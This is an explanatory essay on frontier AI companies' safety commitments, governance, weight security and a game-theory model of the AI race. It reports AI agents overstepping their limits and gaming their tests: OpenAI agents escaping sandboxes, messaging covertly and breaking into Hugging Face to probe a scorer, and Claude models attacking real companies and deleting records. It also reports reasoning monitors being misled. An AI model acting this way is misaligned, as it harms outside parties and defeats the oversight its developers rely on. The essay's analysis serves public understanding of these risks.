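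Amodei argues that a six-week delay is long in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An estimate by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives this some outside support. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. As WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports, they estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, stopping all such progress for six weeks would lose as much as stopping it for twelve weeks in 2025. The delay did not stop all progress, so the actual loss was smaller.

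Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the similar wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on all frontier developers. He calls Anthropic's version an experiment.

In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the personal blog Tech Trenches makes the sceptic's case. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Its products still came out on schedule, including two new models ten days before it sold shares to the public. The sceptic nevertheless believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. For an outsider, the prospectus is therefore better evidence than the essay.

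Anthropic's shares closed nearly 16 percent higher on the day of the announcement. A stock index was about to add the company, which forced some funds to buy, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. But investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Either they thought it would cost the company little, or they expected the company to make up the cost through its reputation for caution. In both cases, a less principled company might also have chosen to delay.

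An earlier delay probably set Anthropic back more. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had likely given up much of a several-month lead. He made that estimate himself and has an interest in making it large, but the model was ready to sell, and the public could see that it wasn't on the market.

For Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute lists a broader safety framework and good watermarks as the main signs of progress. For Meta, it lists a more detailed framework and payments to people who report dangerous flaws. It lists none for xAI. These measures are all smaller sacrifices than halting a training run. Judged by their sacrifices, Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest claims to be safety-focused, though OpenAI's sacrifices are more recent and mostly followed its own accidents.

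### Promises that depend on rivals

These companies withdrew some of their firmest promises in the same year that they gave up the most. Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have before it trains or releases more capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause if the safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, from February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

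Anthropic argued in its defence that the world might become less safe if responsible developers stopped while less careful ones carried on. This is the replacement argument, which the company first used to justify building dangerous models and now uses to justify building them before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic had hoped that its original policy would lead other companies to adopt similar ones, and it now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

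OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025, when, according to 80,000 Hours, it updated its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped commitments to pause alone, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose experts complained of moving goalposts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established a durable replacement.

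A developer's promise to pause for safety only when it has a comfortable lead fails when a pause matters most. Suppose the developer finds a problem that takes six weeks to fix. If it is 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival, it will pause to fix the problem and still be six weeks ahead. If it is only four weeks ahead, the same pause would leave it two weeks behind, so it will carry on. The second case is more dangerous because the rival is also in a hurry and has the same reason to skip its own fixes.

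The use of AI in AI research makes this worse. 80,000 Hours points out that if a rival's systems could do all the work of its researchers, the rival might make several months' worth of progress during a one-month pause. At three times the ordinary pace, a rival would make 18 weeks of ordinary progress during a six-week pause, and even the developer with a 12-week lead would fall behind. So as a company's models become more dangerous, it also needs a longer lead to pause without falling behind.

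When several companies make the same conditional promise, the least careful of them can set the standard for everyone. If one releases a model without proper safeguards, a second may relax its own, which gives a third an excuse to do the same. Suspecting that a competitor has relaxed its safeguards can have the same effect. OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

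Conditional promises have some merit. People who cooperate only while others do can sustain cooperation for a long time if each can see what the others are doing. A conditional promise may also be more honest than an absolute one that the company would break under pressure. But the companies can't yet check on one another well enough to sustain this kind of cooperation. And the second premise of Anthropic's argument requires a careful developer to behave differently from a careless one in a close race, when these clauses permit it to behave the same way.

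The leaders' later statements go further than their companies' written policies. In September 2026 Altman wrote that no competitive pressure within America should justify recklessness or let capabilities run ahead of alignment and monitoring, as Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 clause. Anthropic's delay in November did not depend on any rival doing the same, even though Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's prospectus that it would not slow down on its own. Both companies have recently been more careful than their rules require, but they remain free to stop taking that extra care at any time.

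### What binds them

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 founding document promised to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. A purpose this broad rules out very little, since directors could cite it to justify either pausing or racing ahead so that someone worse does not win.

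Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is more unusual. The trustees are supposed to represent the public purpose rather than the investors, and they hold a special share that lets them elect four of the seven directors. The seven founders together hold another special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) notes that public shareholders cannot outvote either the trustees or the founders.

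This structure protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to be less careful. Amazon and Google will together hold 28.4 percent of its stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, but their shares have no votes. The structure offers much less protection if the founders themselves become less careful. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left, and he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

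Anthropic's sale of shares to the public was a new test of the structure. The company filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the public version followed in October. Trading began on the Nasdaq on November 19, after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each in the largest initial offering on record. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

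Anthropic used the prospectus to tell investors about its mission and to warn them not to rely on it. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" in 318 pages, and found an admission that Anthropic cannot assure anyone it will achieve that purpose. The listed risks include catastrophic or existential harm to humanity. Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. These warnings don't oblige Anthropic to put safety first, but they give it some legal cover if it does, because shareholders cannot easily claim they weren't told.

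Another part of the prospectus supports the opposite view. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. A month later, Amodei called for laws to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. The two positions are compatible if people stay in charge of the process, but Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to keep their role small.

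Anthropic's most enforceable promises are probably its contracts for computing power. By the end of September, it had signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895 billion, almost entirely for computing infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. (Asianet Newsable gives slightly higher figures.) It promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. It also agreed to pay SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the machines are running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic must pay for some of this capacity even if it goes unused.

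Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. The payments due in the next year would consume all of that, and its total commitments are about 13 times as large. Anthropic can afford a short pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September and raised roughly $105 billion more in November, enough to cover next year's payments about three times over. It could also use idle training computers to serve customers. But it can meet the later payments only if sales keep growing, and a long period without better models would endanger that growth. Nobody can sue Anthropic for weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy, as a supplier could if it failed to pay.

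OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which the foundation that succeeded its original non-profit appoints the directors of the business. Its history shows that formal control can mean little in practice. When the non-profit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's money and computers, offered to hire him and the staff, and he was back within days. The Future of Life Institute also wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share offering in June 2026, though Altman has since signalled that the offering will not go ahead while the safety risks are mounting.

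The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against executives' wishes. It asked Meta to set up audits of its safety framework, and it found that xAI's danger thresholds do not bind the company in practice. Governments can do more than any internal body. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the United States Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days on national security grounds.

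Independent evaluators working inside the companies are now a third possibility, besides company promises and government orders. In September Anthropic committed to taking in such evaluators and giving them access like that of employees, and OpenAI followed. They could check whether a training run began in January and what the researchers did during the 14-day wait. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, approves of the idea but says the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also observes that Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as its real safety framework and wrote a separate one to satisfy California law, which is the only one the state can enforce.

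### The case for treating Anthropic as an ordinary company

Some critics within the effective altruism movement, from which Anthropic has drawn many supporters and staff, think the company no longer deserves the benefit of the doubt. They accuse its leaders of going back on safety commitments, weakening its scaling policy without saying so plainly, working to water down laws in California, New York and Europe, and using concealed severance terms that stopped former staff from criticising the company. They conclude that employees should demand much stronger governance and otherwise regard Anthropic as one more company racing to build more capable AI.

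Their most damaging charge is that Anthropic advanced the frontier of AI after suggesting it would not. Two early investors came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the limits of AI ability and would release only models that matched what others already offered. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said advanced the frontier. Some Anthropic employees have replied that this was never an explicit commitment, only a description of priorities at the time. It is hard to prove that Anthropic broke a promise, because the evidence for one is mostly people's memories of private conversations. But several people independently formed the same impression, and the company did change course without announcing it. The dropped pause pledge is easier to judge because both versions of the policy are public.

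These critics also ask what evidence would make Anthropic stop. Amodei writes in his November essay that the company would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Neither this statement nor the company's 2023 promise to warn the world specifies a test result or event that would settle the question, or a person outside the company who could decide it. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice in time.

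A more general argument holds that it hardly matters who runs these companies, because only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier. Frontier models need enormous amounts of compute, which only giant technology companies and large investors can pay for. Those backers will not spend billions on a model that its makers might withhold for the good of humanity when a less scrupulous developer would take the money. A company that wants to stay at the frontier must therefore behave as if it cared only about profit, and any charter or trust will last only until it conflicts with that aim. *AI companies are just companies*, an opinion article in FT Chinese, also concludes that, within the law, companies will always put profit before principle.

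On this argument, safety is still often profitable, because customers want reliable models and a company that sells to banks and hospitals has good commercial reasons to prevent disasters. Profit and safety conflict when being first is worth so much that a company will accept a serious risk to get there, as is likely in a close race towards superintelligence.

Anthropic's share offering counts somewhat against the strictest version of this argument. Anthropic had told investors it might sacrifice revenue for safety, yet they paid a record sum for shares that give them no control, and didn't insist on a promise to maximise profit. They may have bought the shares because they expected the sacrifices to stay small. Anthropic's revenue has kept growing despite what it has given up so far, so its record fits both a company that puts safety first and one that treats safety as a good long-term investment.

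Some insiders share these doubts. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports his charge that the two companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, and are racing straight towards AI that improves itself. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. His resignation is a sacrifice too, and his experience covers both companies, but he provided no documents that would let others check his judgement of their priorities. Neither company immediately responded to reporters' questions.

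Amodei published his first essay on slowing the industry a few days after Coxon resigned. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". In January 2027 Anthropic has to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin the postponed training run. Waiting will do little harm to its competitive position if it still has the best model on the market. If a rival has overtaken it and it waits anyway, outsiders will have much stronger evidence that it can stay cautious in a close race.

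## Whether careful developers can keep hold of their own models

Anthropic said it postponed its next training run partly because it needed time to secure its model weights. Keeping hold of a dangerous model takes ability as well as good intentions, and several events in 2026 tested whether developers have that ability.

A developer can lose hold of a model in two ways. The model may act outside the limits the developer set, even if its weights never leave the company's computers. Or someone else may copy the weights or use the model without permission.

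### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own with software tools. Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have had no route to the internet or to other agents. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

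Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave notes for one another in a service OpenAI ran for installing software, and they used flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

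OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days in all. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers, but expected the scorer to reject any they had reached by cheating. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

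Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on July 16, as Hiscott and Hendrycks recount in *AISN #78* (2026). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data, not yet knowing that the attackers were its own agents. On July 19 an alarm flagged agents inside OpenAI's own research systems, and a day later investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21, ten days after the break-in began.

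OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the security test but advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after heavy use by agents had knocked out the software service, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the service and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. This could happen without bad intentions, because although people noticed that something was wrong, those in charge of the July response did not know how much the agents had been communicating or why it mattered.

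OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the weights of the model that had led the attack, stopped running it, and paused some other training. It also restricted its research systems' access to the internet and expanded the monitors that read agents' written reasoning and can call staff at any hour. OpenAI estimates that the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, though it is easier to catch an incident one has already studied.

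### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on July 23. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest case dating from April. It published the findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

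All three break-ins happened in tests that involved an outside company, Irregular. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. The model recognised that the company was real in all four runs of that test, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third, unreleased model broke into another company, worked out that its target was real and stopped.

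Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence in front of it. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The company now says that the models' reasoning was biased, leading them to interpret evidence in ways that let them carry on, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. It also thinks the third model may have stopped by luck, since that model usually continued when the researchers repeated the run.

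The September report added a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic missed it in its first search and came across it in August while gathering records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

| Incident | Who found it | Time from break-in to disclosure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its agents four days after the announcement | 10 days | Model locked away, more barriers and monitors |
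| Three break-ins by Claude | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to three or four months | Testing paused, new rules for outside testers |
| Fourth break-in by Claude | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | Seven to eight months | Much wider search |

Anthropic published the first three incidents only six days after learning of them. Most of the delay came earlier, while the company was unaware they had happened. The office of U.S. Rep. Casar complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

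On August 4 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during another test run by an outsider. This time the testers had given it internet access on purpose. Anthropic described its response to all these incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It built a system that blocks attempted escapes and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to close off the internet by default, tell the model what is off limits, watch each run live and confirm beforehand that every task has a solution.

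The kind of monitor OpenAI now relies on may have a serious weakness. When Anthropic tried its new reasoning monitors on the Mythos 5 record, they missed the attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking system reliably caught this behaviour. A developer that depends mainly on reading what its models write could therefore miss exactly the cases in which its own reasoning has misled the model.

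### Unauthorised use and the theft of weights

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group with a private chat channel got into Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most closely guarded model of the spring, on the day the company announced Project Glasswing. The group went through a contractor's systems and guessed the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the guess relied on information hackers had taken from another company. Later in April the group was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

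Unauthorized use of a model is a smaller loss than theft, because the developer can cut off the people responsible. But it has to know about them first, and it has to control its suppliers as well as its own staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, describes another lapse involving contractors. Anthropic runs filters to prevent its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for about 11 months, until April 2026, they did not run on those chats. Few threats worry the company's leaders more than biological weapons, so this is a clear case of a developer failing to do what it intended.

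If someone copies a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, proposed five levels of security, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop. Level one stops amateurs, level two stops professional hackers, and level three stops criminal syndicates and insiders. Level four stops the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level five stops their highest-priority operations.

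According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a December report on findings by the Financial Times, security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three, meaning they can withstand conventional cyberattacks but remain vulnerable to the most capable foreign intelligence services. The rating comes from two unnamed people, so outsiders cannot check it, but neither company claimed a higher level in the replies ProtoThema reports. Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed attackers required more investment and government help. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic lists preventing the theft of its models as a goal and says it must improve quickly.

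These assessments describe a weakness, not a theft. That is only partly reassuring, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place, and the developer may never find out.

Anthropic had already made a large effort to improve its security. In April 2026 it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused work on most new product features. Anthropic says it reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The company admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those in outside companies' systems, where all four of its break-ins began. If the December rating is right, Anthropic was also still well short of the security needed to stop a determined state. Going further would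 mean stricter limits on who can see and use research, which could slow a company relative to its rivals.

The Hugging Face attack is also a reason to expect more capable thieves. The agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, although OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. OpenAI expects other models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and warns in its technical report that attackers will use groups of agents deliberately. Thieves may also want AI companies' undisclosed discoveries as well as model weights. In December the United States National Security Agency warned that these discoveries posed a significant threat to encryption, though officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

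### How theft changes the argument

The replacement argument is weakest when a model is stolen. If a criminal group steals Claude, Anthropic has supplied the group with a model it could not have built. Most governments could not currently build one either. The thief can also run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

In the invented example of competing developers, the careful one had a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that someone steals its model, and a thief would have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The possibility of theft adds a risk of 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent. If the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.96 × 0.97, or about 6.9 percent. Even if the developer used the model with perfect care, the 3 percent would remain unless it improved its security or didn't train the model.

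How much difference a theft makes depends on what else the thief could steal. If a rival has an equally capable model with equally weak protection, a spy who failed to steal Anthropic's model could try the rival's instead, so a theft from Anthropic would matter less. Judging by the reported ratings, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be in roughly this position. But a spy with two targets still has two chances to succeed, and the reasoning doesn't apply if one company is far ahead, because nobody else then has a model as good. A long lead makes a careful developer's restraint more valuable, but it also makes its weights more attractive to steal.

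A small group that stole a frontier model might struggle to find enough computers to run it, but a large state would not. Amodei fears authoritarian states more than criminals, and those states are also the attackers that a company at level three is least able to stop. If a developer builds a stronger model to stay ahead of such a state, the state could steal it.

### Why the incidents cannot rank the developers

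The disclosed break-ins consist of four by Claude in Anthropic's tests and one very large one by OpenAI's agents. These counts are weak evidence of which company controls its models better, because they depend on how many risky tests each company runs, how often something goes wrong, how often anyone notices, and how often the company tells the public.

Suppose two developers each run 100,000 tests. At the first, five tests end in a break-in, and the developer finds four and publishes all four. At the second, 20 tests end in a break-in, but the developer finds only two and publishes one. The second developer has four times as many break-ins but publishes a quarter as many, so it appears to control its models better.

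The real figures are no easier to compare. Anthropic's first search found three incidents involving six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but a later search found another incident in records the first had missed. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they recruited and encouraged one another, so they were not 700 separate failures. The two companies' tests and models also differed.

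In July Anthropic compared its incidents with OpenAI's. It pointed out that it had found its own by reviewing its records, and that Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to escape. OpenAI's agents did something more difficult and more alarming, but OpenAI had at least built a barrier for them to break, while Anthropic went months without checking that one existed. And Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had been open about its own failure.

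Careful developers may have more incidents of this kind than careless ones. All of these models were in security tests with safeguards turned off, because the testers needed to know what the models could do. A company that never ran such tests would never have such an accident, but it would know less about the models it released. The most capable models also have more chances to cause trouble, since a weak one could not have broken into Hugging Face.

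A single company's openness can also vary. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic signed its agreement with METR one day after the Financial Times revealed that the company had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute. The agreement is generous, giving METR at least eight weeks, wide access to records, and interviews with employees who may share confidential information. OpenAI had given METR's team more than a thousand complete records, but it could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

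A fair comparison would need an outside body to run the same tests on every company's strongest models, with the same safeguards off and the same limits stated. Anthropic has run a similar comparison of its own models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. Anthropic doubts how far these results apply to the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Nobody has published equivalent figures for all the leading developers.

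The outside body would also have to search each company's past records by the same method. It could plant known break-ins in those records to measure how many the search misses. Developers would need a common duty to report serious incidents by a fixed deadline, so that a lack of reports from a company would be some evidence that it had none to report. After an incident, investigators would need to establish its cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out which safeguards were active, whether the model deceived anyone or would have gone further, whether training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned remedy would work. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

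Security against theft needs a different test, because a company with no known thefts may be well protected, lucky or unaware that it was robbed. With each developer's permission, governments could have the same expert team try to reach its model weights, using the skills and time a hostile state would have. They could then publish each company's security level and how long it took to notice the intruders, without revealing how the team got in.

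## Whether a careful leader speeds up the race

Anthropic's argument holds only if a careful developer at the front does more good than harm, even though it adds a strong competitor to the race. One possible harm is that rivals take less care in response to the competition. In the invented example of two developers and a careful newcomer, whether the newcomer raised or lowered the total risk depended on the size of this response. The example gave no reason to expect any particular size, but a simple model from game theory does.

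### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner has chosen a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working well and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The risk of disaster depends only on the safety level of the team that builds its AI first.

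A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The maximum µ measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. When µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in ability that skimping on safety rarely changes the result. When µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally able and end up taking no precautions.

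The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose two fully hostile teams (*e* = 1) compete with µ = 1.5, and neither knows how able either of them is. If both begin with complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowered its safety by 0.03, its chance of winning would rise by 0.03/1.5, or 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.02 to it. It would also face an extra 3 percent chance of disaster if it won, and since it wins about half the time, that is an expected loss of 0.015. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety.

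The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting safety. But the lower their safety, the less a victory is worth, because it is more likely to end in disaster. At a safety level of 0.75, the same cut gains 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015, which equals the loss, so the teams stop there. The chance of disaster is now 25 percent, and each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had kept complete safety.

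With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), capped at 1. Below that cap, safety falls as hostility grows or more teams join.

The model also covers teams that know more. If each knows its own ability but not the others', more able teams choose higher safety, and the most able team wins. For two fully hostile teams, the safety level is half the team's ability. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the most able team still wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With full hostility, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can keep a safety level of only 0.2, because if it kept more, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. With *e* at 0.5, the same lead supports a safety level of 0.4, because the runner-up minds losing less and will take less risk to avoid it.

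The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give when µ is 1.5.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Three teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Their own ability only | 50% | 33% | 62.5% |
| Everyone's ability | 52% | 30% | 63% |

Lower hostility between teams always reduces the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that they could lower it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging or agreeing on common aims. Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

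Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety that it wouldn't have if it were comfortably ahead or didn't know the rival's position.

The AI industry resembles the case where every team's ability is known, since companies sell their models and outsiders test them. In that case, a developer can make the leader less careful without winning. Suppose the leader is 0.5 ahead of its nearest rival and keeps a safety level of 0.5. If a new company arrives only 0.1 behind, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 90 percent. The newcomer's good intentions do not prevent this, because in this model all teams have the same values and the leader expects the newcomer to take the same risks as any other team.

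### What a careful company would have to contribute

A change to the model shows how much good a newcomer would have to do to offset the risk it adds by entering. In the table, when nobody knows anyone's ability, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 25 to 50 percent. Suppose the third team also publishes a method that lets every team add a unit of safety while losing only *k* units of score. Equilibrium safety becomes µ/(*ken*). With three teams, the chance of disaster returns to 25 percent when *k* is two thirds, so the newcomer has to reduce the score lost per unit of safety by a third for the whole field just to offset its own arrival. If it halves that loss, the chance of disaster falls to zero. It could also offset its arrival by reducing hostility by a third.

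The newcomer needs to contribute less when the field is already crowded. A fourth team only has to make safety a quarter cheaper, and a tenth team a tenth. Founding a careful company was therefore harder to justify when there were two or three serious competitors than it would be with ten.

Now suppose the careful company is the leader, everyone knows it is 0.2 ahead, and hostility is full. An ordinary leader would keep a safety level of 0.2, for an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the careful leader instead refuses to go below 0.8, and its rival believes it, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.6 and has no reason to cut further. The careful leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls to about 40 percent.

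This works only if the rival wants to avoid a disaster as much as everyone else does. A rival that thinks the danger is imaginary might take no precautions whatever the leader did. Disaster would then be certain if the leader refused to compete, while the chance of disaster would be about 80 percent if it competed and kept a safety level just under 0.2. So the same model that supports restraint against a rival that understands the danger also supports racing against a rival that does not. Karnofsky's case for staying in the race therefore depends on his belief that many people in the industry do not take the risks seriously or do not mind them.

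None of these percentages is a forecast, and the model leaves out a lot. Armstrong and colleagues note that real teams would have imprecise information, different levels of hostility and doubts about how safe their own systems were. The model also treats safety only as a disadvantage, although customers pay for reliable products, and it includes no government that could punish a careless winner. Because it also leaves out time, it can show that competition makes the winner less careful, but not that competition brings dangerous AI forward by a year or two. For people who want more time to learn how to control AI, that earlier arrival may be the greater harm.

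### Amodei's race to the top

Anthropic answers that a careful company changes how companies compete. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes three ways the "race to the top" is supposed to do this: published safety methods, good practices that attract recruits, and openness about the risks. Karnofsky described much the same three to Wiblin.

Amodei's best evidence comes from recruiting. Many people who accept a job at Anthropic say they chose it because of a particular practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is mostly implicit and decentralised.

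If this is true, safety work can do more than slow a team down. A published method makes safety easier for everybody, as *k* does in the modified model, and a practice that wins recruits or customers can even make a company faster. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders cannot check his account. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, likes the recruiting effect but suspects that it may make people seem to care more about safety than they do. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic will praise whatever Anthropic is known for, and the other company may draw the wrong conclusion about what recruits want. He adds that such a mistake would usually have good effects.

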